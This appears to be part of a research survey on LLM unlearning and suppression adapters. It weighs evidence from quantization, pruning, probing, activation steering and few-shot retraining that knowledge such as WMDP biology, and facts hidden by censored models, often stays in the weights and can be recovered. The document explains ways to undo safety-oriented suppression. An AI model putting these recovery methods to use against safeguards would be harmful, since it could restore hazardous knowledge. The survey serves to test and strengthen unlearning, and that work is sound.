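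Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, measured how much knowledge returns when an unlearned model's weights are rounded to 4 bits. They tested methods that edit all the weights, using the news and Harry Potter parts of the MUSE benchmark. Models unlearned with a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After 4-bit rounding, they had 83%.

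The table gives their scores for reproducing the Harry Potter books word for word. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler variant of gradient ascent that stops lowering an answer's probability once the answer is much less likely than in the original model.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
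| Gradient ascent, KL retain loss | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, prediction retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction retain loss | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |

At full precision, the model in the third row behaves almost exactly like one never trained on the books. At 4 bits, it reproduces their text nearly as well as the 4-bit version of the original model. The last row's apparent success does not extend to questions *about* the books, where that model's score rose from 2.9 to 33.7 at 4 bits, compared with 24.1 for the 4-bit model never trained on them. Two more elaborate 4-bit methods, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave similar results on the news data. Gradient ascent with no retain loss stayed at zero after rounding, but only because it had destroyed the model.

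Rounding also raised RMU's word-for-word score, from 14.2 to 50.5. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Before rounding, this RMU model scored zero even on the questions it was supposed to keep answering, so rounding partly repaired a broken model. A well-tuned RMU model might behave differently.

An edit smaller than the step size can survive rounding if it moves a weight across a rounding boundary, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues' explanation of the effect, that an edit must exceed the step size to survive, is too simple. With a step size of 0.1, for example, an edit of 0.01 takes a weight from 0.345 to 0.355, which rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, about one such edit in ten crosses a boundary and grows to ten times its size, so the average change stays the same. But rounding destroys the coordination between edits, because it replaces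 many small edits that worked together with a few large jumps in scattered places. Whether that undoes the unlearning is an empirical question, so the measurements matter more than the explanation.

An independent replication found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. The replication also covered pruning, which compresses a model by setting its smallest weights to zero. On the forget set, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.992 for the original model and 0.104 for a model that had never learned about the authors in that set.

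| Method (edits to the model's own weights) | Uncompressed | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.028 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.088 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |

SimNPO held up best against rounding, and its weight changes were two to four times as large as those of the other methods, but pruning 30% of the weights still undid its effect. Gradient ascent's largest edits fell disproportionately on weights that were already small. In one type of feed-forward matrix, 76% of these edits were in the smallest tenth of the weights, which pruning removes first.

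The same pruning made the gradient-ascent model more useful. Its general score had dropped to 0.465 during unlearning, and 20% pruning raised it to 0.637, close to the 0.648 of the model that never learned the authors. A company that compresses the model and checks only its general performance could restore the forgotten knowledge by accident and would see only an improvement.

### Where merged adapters survive

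Those results all concern edits to the model's own weights, and the most direct evidence on merged adapters points the other way. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) trained LoRA adapters to forget the MUSE texts in Llama-2-7B, merged them, and then rounded the weights to 4 bits.

They expected LoRA to help because training so few parameters allows much larger steps without ruining the model. They used learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and above, while full-weight unlearning typically uses 10⁻⁵ or less. The constant α in the LoRA formula enlarges the update further. Zhang, Wang and colleagues saw 75.6% recitation after rounding when they used gradient ascent and a KL retain loss on Harry Potter. In the same setting, the merged adapters kept both recitation and knowledge of the books near zero at 4 bits. The adapters also did less damage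 to the material the model was meant to keep. With NPO and a prediction loss, the 4-bit model scored 58.1 on that material, against 50.2 for the full-weight edit.

So rounding does not reliably undo a merged suppression adapter, and developers now have a plausible method for making one survive compression. But as with UUE on TOFU, a score near zero is lower than missing knowledge alone would produce. The reference model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used had never been trained on the novels, yet it scored 28.9 on the same kind of question at full precision. Surviving rounding shows that an edit is large, but the knowledge may still be in the weights.

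Rounding can erase a merged adapter's updates if they are small. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) uses a LoRA adapter to repair accuracy that a model lost through compression, not for unlearning. When the adapter was merged into the 4-bit weights and these were rounded again, 34% of its effect remained in an attention matrix, 2% in a dense matrix, and 18% in the model's final prediction scores. This is the worst case for rounding, because the weights already lay exactly on grid points, so any change of less than half a step was lost. The adapter was therefore kept separate, which takes up 42 megabytes.

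Leaving a suppression adapter unmerged beside a compressed model keeps it effective but also leaves it detachable. The alternative is to make the edit larger, but doing this in the model's own weights can damage its other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the network with the strongest gradients on the forget set. With gradient ascent and a prediction loss, the model reproduced none of the Harry Potter text even at 4 bits, but its score on TriviaQA, a general quiz, fell from 6.7 to zero before any rounding. The NPO version kept its quiz score, but its score on the retain questions fell from 57.0 to 46.1. The team describes the method as very sensitive to its settings.

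### Distilling suppression into LoRA weights

Besides making a larger edit to the output, a developer could try to change how the model represents the subject internally, so that less of the knowledge remains in the model. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, with a method now called ERUF and earlier called KIF. They describe the goal in their subtitle as a move from suppression to "erasure".

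ERUF first compares the model's activations on prompts about one person with its activations on other prompts. The average difference, after standardising, gives a direction v, the person's "signature". A small temporary module then splits each activation into a part along v and a part perpendicular to it. If the part along v is unusually large, the module shrinks it and leaves the rest unchanged.

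The temporary module is a detachable suppression adapter, so Mahmood and colleagues use it as a teacher. Whenever it is triggered, they save the prompt, the suppressed answer and the original answer, and they train a LoRA adapter to prefer the suppressed one. Some additional loss terms lower the probability of the facts and the person's name, and others keep the model's behaviour steady on harmless prompts. They can then remove the temporary module.

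The remaining component is an ordinary LoRA adapter, and merging it into the weights stops anyone from detaching it. In the paper's listed settings, however, the adapter has rank 4 and changes only the query, value and output matrices of the attention layers. The feed-forward networks, from which the signatures were taken, keep their original weights even after a merge.

Mahmood and colleagues tested unlearning more broadly than most, with a data set of prompts about 11 famous musicians. They tried to recover the forgotten ones through nicknames, descriptions, other languages and prompts that pressed for an answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, recovery succeeded 63.9% of the time before unlearning and 20.2% after ERUF, compared with 54.4% to 74.6% after the four competing methods they tested. ERUF clearly does more than block a name, but prompts in other languages still succeeded 32.8% of the time and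 pressure prompts 34.1%.

The results were weaker on prompts from RWKU, an outside benchmark about famous people. For four of the musicians, the question-answering score fell by about half, from 0.742 to 0.362. The fill-in-the-blank score, which tests memory of the original training text more directly, fell only from 0.788 to 0.601.

The main evidence for "internal" forgetting is a measure called EL10. It is the total probability the model gives to words associated with the person during the first ten tokens of its answer, divided by the same total for the original model. The ratio was 0.052 on Llama-3.1-8B. It was 3.06 on a three-billion-parameter Llama, although that model never output the person's name, and 11.03 on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. Mahmood and colleagues rightly count those two cases as obfuscation. But EL10 is calculated from the model's output probabilities, not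 its internal state, and part of the training loss directly lowers the probability of name tokens. EL10 is a stricter output test, useful for catching models that only avoid the name, but a low ratio can't establish that the facts are gone.

The ERUF paper is more careful in its text than in its subtitle. It presents the results as evidence that the representation has weakened, "not as a formal guarantee of irreversible deletion", and concedes that aggressive fine-tuning might recover more. This roughly matches the middle level in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting. The survey finds no existing method that reliably achieves true forgetting, and it places most gradient-based methods at the level of suppressed behaviour. ERUF arguably reaches the middle level on some models. A stronger claim would require comparing how much training the merged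 model needs to learn about the musicians with how much a model that never knew about them needs.

One of its measurements tracks activations inside the network. On prompts about the forgotten musicians, the activations of Llama-3.1-8B moved 5.9 times as far from their original values as on unrelated prompts. That makes a simple refusal at the last step unlikely. But activations can move a long way and still carry the same facts in a different position, so distance alone doesn't show whether the facts are gone.

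## What probes find inside a suppressed model

A probe is a better test of whether the facts are gone, because it has to read them out of the activations. But a fact stored in the weights shows up in the activations only if the model recalls it on that prompt, and a suppression adapter may prevent that recall. A probe's results therefore depend on where in the network it reads and whether the adapter is on.

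### Training and scoring a probe

*LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from training data to a model's answers, uses a typical recipe. It pairs each question once with a correct answer, labelled 1, and once with an incorrect answer, labelled 0. The frozen model processes both texts, and at every layer the researchers save the activation at the last token, a vector h of usually a few thousand numbers. They then fit a separate logistic regression for each layer:

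p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + c))

Fitting changes only the probe's weights w and constant c, so that p is high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones. The researchers pick the layer whose probe does best on a development set of questions, then score that probe on a separate test set.

A common score for probes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers (the positives) scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers (the negatives) scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by the same positive number doesn't change it.

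*LUMOS* takes its incorrect answers from the model's own output where possible. This makes them plausible, but the probe may learn to distinguish text the model would write from text it wouldn't, without learning which answer is true. This is a particular risk with a suppressed model, which produces wrong answers by design.

A probe may also learn the subject itself. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) uses linear probes because their simplicity makes this less likely, though not impossible. The prompt determines every activation, so in the strict information-theoretic sense, no layer can reveal more about the right answer than the prompt does. The layers only make the answer easier to read. A large enough probe could therefore learn virology from its training questions, answer new ones from the words of the prompt, and make a model that knows no virology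 appear to know it.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), a study of language models that avoid topics sensitive to the Chinese government, shows that a high probe score can mean little. A linear probe separated 24 sensitive prompts from 24 matched controls with 100% accuracy at every layer tested. It did equally well at separating food from technology, and in one model it also reached 100% in nearly all layers with randomly shuffled labels. With 48 examples and 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can fit any labelling.

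On held-out prompts, probes trained on the real labels were 73% to 100% accurate across eight models, compared with about 50% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Frank then held out one topic at a time, such as Tibet, and trained the probe on the others. In each model's best layer, the probe correctly classified 93.8% to 100% of prompts on the held-out topic. This shows that the models represent political sensitivity in a general way, though not that they know any particular fact about Tibet.

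*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) has a stricter design. It uses an artificial grammar, and further training deletes some of the grammar's rules while keeping others. The researchers fit their probe only on sequences that use kept rules, so it can't learn the deleted rules from its own training data. They then test it on sequences where the relevant rule was deleted.

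An equivalent test for hazardous knowledge would be to fit a probe on correct and incorrect answers about harmless biology, then test it on virology. A high score would be good evidence that the model still distinguishes correct virology answers from incorrect ones, but a low score could mean either that the facts are gone or that the model now represents them differently. The most useful baseline is the same probe on a model that never learned virology, because some correct answers can be guessed.

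### Reading before and after the adapter

In the layers before the first adapter, every activation is the same as in the original model, so a probe's accuracy can't fall there. This is true even if the developer has merged the adapter into the base weights. However, early layers may not have computed the answer yet, in which case a probe does badly there in both models.

Directly after an adapter, the activations have changed, but a new probe may still recover everything. Suppose the adapter multiplies the activation by an invertible matrix U, as UUE's inserted layer can. If a probe with weights w worked on h, then one with weights w′ = (U⁻¹)ᵀw works on Uh, because

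w′·(Uh) = w·(U⁻¹Uh) = w·h

The two probes give the same score for every input. For example, an adapter might leave the first of two activation components unchanged and shrink the second 20-fold. The original probe has weights (1, 2), and a positive score means "correct". Its translated version has weights (1, 40), which offsets the shrinking.

| Answer | Before adapter | Original probe | After adapter | Original probe | Translated probe |
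|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (−1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 0.05) | −0.9 | 1 |
| Correct | (1, 1) | 3 | (1, 0.05) | 1.1 | 3 |
| Incorrect | (1, −1) | −1 | (1, −0.05) | 0.9 | −1 |
| Incorrect | (−1, −1) | −3 | (−1, −0.05) | −1.1 | −3 |

After the adapter, the original probe gets only two of four right, which is no better than guessing, while the translated probe gets all four. The model's later layers have the same problem as the original probe. Their weights suit the full-size signal and nobody has adjusted them, so the model may answer at random even though the information still reaches those layers.

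The argument also applies to LoRA at the output of a single matrix. If the original matrix W₀ and the adapted matrix W₁ are both square and invertible, then W₁x = (W₁W₀⁻¹)·W₀x, so W₁W₀⁻¹ serves as U.

In practice, fitting the new probe can be harder than translating the old one, because the new probe needs a weight 20 times as large and many fitting methods penalise large weights. Rescaling every component to the same spread solves this if the adapter shrinks a single component, but not if it shrinks a diagonal direction. Noise can also make fitting harder, since noise of size 0.1 would hardly matter next to a signal of 1 but would obscure one of 0.05.

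If U isn't invertible, it maps some different activations to the same output, and a probe placed directly after it can't distinguish them. In the earlier two-dimensional UUE example, the adapter at full strength has rows (1, −2) and (0, −1). This matrix is invertible, since applying it twice restores the original vector. At half strength, its rows are (1, −1) and (0, 0), so (1, 1) and (2, 2) both become (0, 0). The half-strength adapter therefore destroys information at that point that the full-strength adapter preserves, even though it suppresses less.

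Even an adapter that erases a feed-forward network's output may let the hazardous information through. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total through a skip connection. If x is the total so far, f(x) is the feed-forward network's output and U is the adapter's matrix, the next layer receives x + U·f(x). Setting U to zero deletes everything this network recalls but leaves x intact, including what earlier layers wrote into it. Later layers may also recall the same information themselves. However, the sum can make distinct activations identical, even when U is invertible, and later nonlinear steps can do the same. Algebra alone therefore can't determine what a probe will find after the addition.

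### One feature in a small network

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a network small enough to follow one feature all the way through. Its input x has 16 numbers, each standing for a feature. A feature is absent (zero) 90% of the time and otherwise has a size between 0.2 and 1. An encoder matrix E compresses the input to four numbers, and a decoder matrix D tries to rebuild it:

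h = Ex,  x̂ = ReLU(Dh + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and b is a vector with one constant, called a bias, for each output. Sixteen features have to share four hidden dimensions. In the main test, the team made two of the features, A and B, push h in exactly opposite directions.

After teaching the network to rebuild its inputs, they trained it to stop reporting B:

L = (1/16)·Σ(x̂_i − x_i)² + x̂_B²

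The first term still rewards accurate outputs, including those for B, while the second penalises any output for B. Training changed only the decoder and the biases, and the encoder stayed frozen. This method edits the network's own last layer instead of adding an adapter but, like an adapter, it leaves the earlier weights unchanged.

The loss doesn't require the network to forget anything. If B's true size is t, the best output is t/17, so the simplest solution is to divide B's output by 17. That would leave the AUROC for detecting B unchanged, at 0.853 in a set of 30 such models. Training instead pushed B's score so low that ReLU turned nearly all of its values into zeros.

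In 100 networks with this geometry, the output for B had a mean AUROC of 0.505 after suppression. Restoring one number, B's bias, to a value saved before suppression raised the mean AUROC to 0.815. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the repaired output detected B in only 35.5% of the inputs that contained it. Restoring B's decoder weights as well brings back the old output exactly, as detaching an adapter does.

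Changing the bias works because B still raised its own score in all 100 networks, but the score stayed below the level where ReLU lets anything through. Changing the bias moves this level but can't change the order of the scores. For comparison, the team replaced the suppressed score with its absolute value. The output rose, but it rose most when B was absent, and the AUROC was 0.159. Someone who tested only inputs containing B would have mistaken this for a recovery.

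### When the earlier weights can change

With the encoder frozen, a linear probe on the hidden state detected B with an AUROC of 0.867 after suppression. This had to happen, since nothing before the decoder had changed. Samanta and colleagues then let the encoder train too, at different speeds, in 30 networks:

| Encoder's learning rate relative to the decoder's | Length of B's vector in the encoder | Linear probe, AUROC |
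|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| 0.01 | 0.1623 | 0.806 |
| 0.1 | 0.0126 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 0.0023 | 0.511 |

At the full rate, B's effect on the hidden state shrank almost 90-fold. The linear probe performed close to chance, as did the output after the bias repair, which scored 0.501.

Surprisingly, the penalty on B wasn't needed for this. The team took networks already suppressed with a frozen encoder, unfroze it, and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's vector shrank to 0.0025. When they trained on B's output alone, it shrank only to 0.1756. Their explanation is that B disturbs the other outputs, which share its four dimensions, and no longer helps with anything. With B's vector written as v, the loss on the other outputs is

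L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n)·vᵀHv

where σ² is the variance of B, n the number of features, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to B's contribution. The second term is never negative, so training reduces it by shrinking v. The formula assumes that B is independent of the other features and that the rest of the network stays fixed, but the experiment fits it well.

A suppression adapter leaves the base weights frozen, so this process can't change them. Methods that edit all the weights could benefit from it. However, when the team kept B out of the inputs while training the other outputs, B's vector stayed at exactly 0.2000. Retain sets for unlearning usually leave out the hazardous subject, so they resemble this version more closely. If the analogy holds, ordinary retain training does little to make a model lose its knowledge of virology.

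Gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible probe that combines many small decision rules, could still detect B from the shrunken signal. Their AUROC fell from 0.931 before suppression to 0.722 after the encoder had trained at the full rate. With a little noise added to the hidden state, it fell from 0.915 to 0.502.

The toy data may explain much of the probe's AUROC of 0.722. About 21% of inputs contain none of the other 15 features, so the hidden state is exactly zero without B and slightly off zero with it. A probe that used only this difference would reach an AUROC of about 0.69, but it would fail if noise were added. When a language model processes real text, other features are always present, so a trace this small could be much harder to use.

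Deliberately erasing B from the hidden state with LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to detect a chosen property, reduced detection of B to 0.502. It also more than doubled the error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440, because A and B lay along the same line. If the two directions have a cosine of ρ, a linear edit that removes B and keeps A intact must amplify some activations by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), so no such edit is possible at ρ = −1.

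### What carries over to language models

These networks show that a signal can stay intact inside a model when the output doesn't reveal it, and that traces of a signal can remain when a linear probe fails to find it. We can't tell from them how often either happens in language models, because a fact about a virus isn't a single input number and a language model recalls it over many layers.

Even small changes to the toy model alter the results. With an extra trainable layer before the output, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, suppression shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007 but left the AUROC at 0.851, so there was no loss of detection for the bias to reverse. When the network learned its own directions for A and B, restoring the bias raised the AUROC from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 before suppression.

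Samanta and colleagues also tested a tiny transformer with a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Raising the suppressed token's bias increased its probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. Raising any token's bias makes that token more probable on every input, whether or not it belongs there, so the team rightly doesn't claim this as recovery. They also stress that the bias repair needs a saved copy of the old value, so it helps explain the mechanism but isn't a practical attack.

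### ELM and its low probe scores

The most relevant evidence from a full-sized model seems to point the other way. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, introduced ELM, which trains LoRA adapters to make a model write about a subject like a novice. For a text X, the target is

P_new(X) ∝ P(X)·(P(X | novice) / P(X | expert))^η

P(X | novice) is the probability the original model assigns to text X after an introduction attributing it to someone who knows nothing about bioweapons, and P(X | expert) is the probability it assigns when the introduction attributes the text to a specialist. Words that an expert would be more likely than a novice to use become less likely, and η controls the strength of this effect.

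On Zephyr-7B, ELM lowered the WMDP biology score from 64.4% to 29.7% and the cybersecurity score from 44.3% to 27.2%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 56.6%. Gandikota and colleagues then trained linear probes to pick the right answer from the activations, using Li and colleagues' setup for RMU. They report accuracy close to random guessing in all layers for both subjects. Probe scores were also low for RMU, which edits the model's own weights. RepNoise, which they trained as a LoRA adapter like ELM, left some cybersecurity knowledge that the probes could read.

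ELM's adapters have rank 4 and sit in layers 4 to 7 of the model's 32. The layers before them are unchanged, so low probe scores can be evidence of erasure only from layer 4 onwards.

The adapter must also have been active or merged when the team took those readings, because otherwise the probes would score the same as on unmodified Zephyr-7B. If the adapter is separate, detaching it restores the original biology score, however low the probe scores were. Merging it would change the stored weights in four layers and leave those in the other 28 unchanged.

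Low probe scores in the later layers still suggest that ELM does more than teach the model to refuse at the last step, since that would leave the right answer readable until then. ELM evidently interferes earlier, so the unmodified layers after it never produce the answer in a form that a linear probe can read. But these scores only measure recall with the adapter in place. In the paper's own fine-tuning test, a harsher check than probing, the biology score rose back to 42.2%.

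### Probes that write out the answer

A linear probe may also fail because it is too weak. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, point out that a probe choosing among four options fails as soon as unlearning disturbs their ranking. Their probes generate whole answers instead. For each layer, the researchers copy the model's decoder, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for every token. They train this copy on the answers to 80% of the forget questions, keeping the unlearned model fixed, and test it on the other 20%.

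Let W be the decoder, and suppose some direction v satisfies Wv = λ·(1, …, 1). Moving the activation along v then adds the same amount to every token's score. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on differences between scores, so the output doesn't change. A model could therefore store a full answer along v without affecting its text. The paper builds a theorem on this, but the theorem's bound on leakage through the output holds the prompt fixed. With the prompt fixed, a sampled token carries no information about the true answer in any model, suppressed or not. The algebra is therefore more convincing than the theorem, but it proves only that such hiding is possible.

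The experiments cover several methods that edit the model's own weights, on TOFU, news articles from MUSE, and WMDP biology. In most cases, the probes recovered more information from the hidden layers than appeared in the models' output. For example, one question was about the year in which the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, a Llama-2-7B model answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. After SimNPO, the model answered 2000 and the probe again gave 2005.

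For the WMDP test, the team rewrote the biology questions without answer options and had a language model grade the replies. RMU had looked best in the multiple-choice format, scoring 31.2% on Zephyr-7B against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Under this generative probe, RMU leaked substantially more than SimNPO and NPO, although Li and colleagues' linear probes had found little. ELM passed the same linear test, but a generative probe may well find more in ELM models too.

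These probes are more prone to the opposite error, however. For Llama-2-7B, a decoder has about 131 million parameters, enough to learn a lot from the training answers. Testing on held-out questions guards against plain memorising, but the 400 TOFU questions concern only 20 invented authors, so splitting by question lets the probe train on other facts about the same people. The main results compare the unlearned models with the original and with their own outputs. A probe trained the same way on a model that was never trained on these authors would show how much of the score comes from guesswork or from what the probe itself learned.

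Reisizadeh and colleagues also used their probes in a training method, PARS, which alternates between improving the probes and changing the model so that the probes fail. After this training, the layer-28 probe answered the stag-party question with "2 Silicon Valley techies". Passing the probe test is weaker evidence for PARS than for other methods, because PARS trains the model to pass it. Further training on a small part of the forgotten news still raised the model's score for word-for-word recall from 0.9 to 26.8.

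### Knowledge behind political censorship

Censored models are products that companies trained to suppress certain subjects, and here too the probe result alone proves little. Frank's probes detect that a prompt concerns a sensitive subject. A model needs this ability to avoid the subject, but it can have the ability without using it. Yi-1.5-9B recognised the sensitive prompts and refused none of them in English. Likewise, a probe that recognises virology questions in a suppressed model doesn't show that the model retains virology knowledge, because a selective suppression adapter also depends on recognising those questions.

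Frank therefore intervened. For a unit vector v that points from ordinary to sensitive prompts, the intervention changes the activation to

h′ = h − α·(h·v)·v

In three models, this produced accurate answers to 17 of 32 questions, up from 15, and reduced evasive ones from 6 to 4. Frank interprets this as removing censorship from models that already had the facts, but a gain of two accurate answers is little support for that. In a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, 39% of the answers named the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and 1% were accurate. Frank infers that this model stores the facts and the censorship together. But the test on Qwen3-8B used strengths from 2 to 20, and α = 1 already removes the direction completely. At α = 8, the component along v becomes −7 times its original size, so wrong answers at such strengths are weak evidence about what the model knows.

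GLM-Z1-9B gave detailed and historically accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. The facts are in the model's weights, but whether it states them depends on the language of the question.

In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, Sanchez (2026) uses an adapter to bring out suppressed facts instead of hiding them. The adapter has 786,000 parameters and sits after the last layer of frozen Qwen3 models, just before they score the next token. The test uses 31 true statements on subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang, each with false alternatives that follow the official line. A model passes on a statement if it gives it a higher probability than every alternative.

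After training on 15 of the statements, the adapter made the models pass all 15. On the other 16, the average pass rate was between 11% and 39%, depending on model size and adapter type, compared with 6.5% without the adapter. The adapter didn't break any of the ten general facts that Sanchez checked. It also made a 14-billion-parameter chat model answer questions about Tiananmen and Xinjiang more openly, provided it acted only on the token the model was about to write. So a small change after the last layer can reverse which answer a model ranks higher without changing anything before it.

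The held-out gain is harder to interpret because the 6.5% baseline probably comes from a different way of turning hidden states into scores. Run normally, the eight-billion-parameter model passes 14 of the 31 statements, or 45%, and random selections of 16 should average about the same. The adapter's results on new statements are no better than that. Most of these tests used models that had not yet been through chat training, so their preference for the official version presumably came from their general training text.

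The adapter may not need the facts. All the false alternatives follow the Chinese government's official line, so the adapter could learn from 15 examples to rank statements critical of the government higher, and this alone would flip some new rankings. Training the same adapter on a model whose training data never mentioned these events would show how much of the effect comes from knowledge in the frozen weights.

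## How further training brings suppressed knowledge back

Someone who has only the merged weights can't detach the adapter, but they can train the model further. If the missing answers return after training on a few examples, the facts were probably still in the weights. Researchers call this test elicitation by fine-tuning. RMU performs poorly on this test, although it holds up well against linear probes.

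### Why a little training can be enough

While the suppressing change stays in place, further training only has to cancel its effect, not relearn the facts. For a merged LoRA adapter, the update that cancels it exactly is −(α/r)·BA, which has the same low rank as the adapter. Training is unlikely to produce exactly this update, but any change that restores the original computation on virology questions is enough.

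A small example shows how this differs from learning the facts anew. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to question i over a wrong one with probability

p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−g·k_i))

Here k_i stands for the stored fact and g for a switch that all the facts share. In the original model, g = 1 and every k_i = 3, so it is right 95% of the time. Suppression sets g to 0 but leaves every k_i at 3. A model that never learned the subject has g = 1 and every k_i = 0, so it answers at chance, as the suppressed model does.

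Both then take one training step of size 0.5 on question 1, with the loss L = −log p₁. The gradients are

∂L/∂g = −(1 − p₁)·k₁,  ∂L/∂k₁ = −(1 − p₁)·g

In the suppressed model, only the first is nonzero, and the step raises g from 0 to 0.75. In the other model, only the second is nonzero, and k₁ rises from 0 to 0.25.

| Model | Question 1 (trained) | Question 2 (not trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 50% → 90% | 50% → 90% |
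| Never learned the subject | 50% → 56% | 50% → 50% |

Opening the switch also brings back the answer to question 2, which was not in the training data. The model that never learned the subject has to be trained on each fact separately.

The example assumes that the facts share one switch. If each fact had its own switch, training on question 1 would not bring back the answer to question 2. Real suppression is probably somewhere between these two cases. In the LUNAR test, cancelling a single direction restored all of the forgotten contracts, which looks very much like a shared switch.

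### Teaching or uncovering

Fine-tuning may teach the knowledge instead of uncovering it, which is the main difficulty with this test. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues retrained their BLADE models, which suppress knowledge with LoRA adapters, with one pass over the forget set. They report that both BLADE and a rival method "suffer under this attack". But the forget set contains the suppressed facts, so the result can't distinguish recovery from new learning.

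Training on different facts helps only if they are independent of the facts in the test, and this condition easily fails. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5, which is older than the TOFU benchmark, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about other invented authors it had never seen. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can exploit.

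To test whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights, Deeb and Roger randomly split the facts it should have removed into a training part T and a test part V. They choose facts so that knowing T doesn't help anyone guess V. They then retrain the unlearned model on T and measure its accuracy on V. If the facts are independent, any knowledge of V that returns must already have been in the weights.

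The researchers mainly used Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and three methods that train the model itself, without a suppression adapter: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on random wrong answers. One data set had questions about the years of twentieth-century events, one used subjects from MMLU, and one was a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They used plain text for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because a method should remove a fact regardless of its format.

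Their recovery rate is

accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods when unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Guessing contributes about 25 points to both accuracies, so a recovery rate of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of the facts survived. If the original model scored 60%, for example, that rate would mean a score of 52.8%, which keeps 79% of the original's lead over guessing. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery either. On the historical dates, accuracy on V returned to a high level even after RMU had lowered accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

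As a control, Deeb and Roger used birth years of randomly generated people, which nobody can infer from one another. A model with no earlier training on these birth years scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, so retraining on T adds almost no knowledge of V.

The same data also produced their one result in favour of unlearning. They fine-tuned a model on the birth years and then used unlearning to remove them. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for the other two methods stayed below 35%, not far above chance. They suspect that a short extra training phase stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. If so, benchmarks with invented facts, such as TOFU, make unlearning look more robust than it would be for virology.

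One of their stress tests resembles a suppression adapter. They froze the second half of a model's layers and trained the first half on the birth years until the model reached 98% accuracy. They then froze the first half and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birth years, so unlearning could not change the weights that had learned the facts. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birth years to be forgotten and was 82% on those to be kept. Retraining quickly brought the forgotten ones back to 83%, level with those they had not tried to suppress.

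This is a useful check on the test, because here we know the facts were still there. The retain set also contained the same kind of fact as the forget set, which should have favoured suppressing each person's facts separately, yet the knowledge came back anyway. A low recovery rate would prove less because, as Deeb and Roger concede, training on T might leave V hidden if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

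### Ten general-biology questions

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024; journal version 2025), Łucki, Wei and colleagues tested how few training examples bring suppressed knowledge back. They compared three suppressed versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the public RMU model. They trained the second with NPO and a retain loss, and the third with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer refusals, as an example of ordinary safety training.

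RMU edits the weights of a few early layers, and NPO and DPO fine-tune the model itself, so none of the three is a detachable adapter. The experiment uses LoRA only for retraining. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, before retraining | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| WMDP biology, after 5 forget-set examples | – | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
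| WMDP biology, after 10 retain-set examples | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| MMLU, before retraining | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

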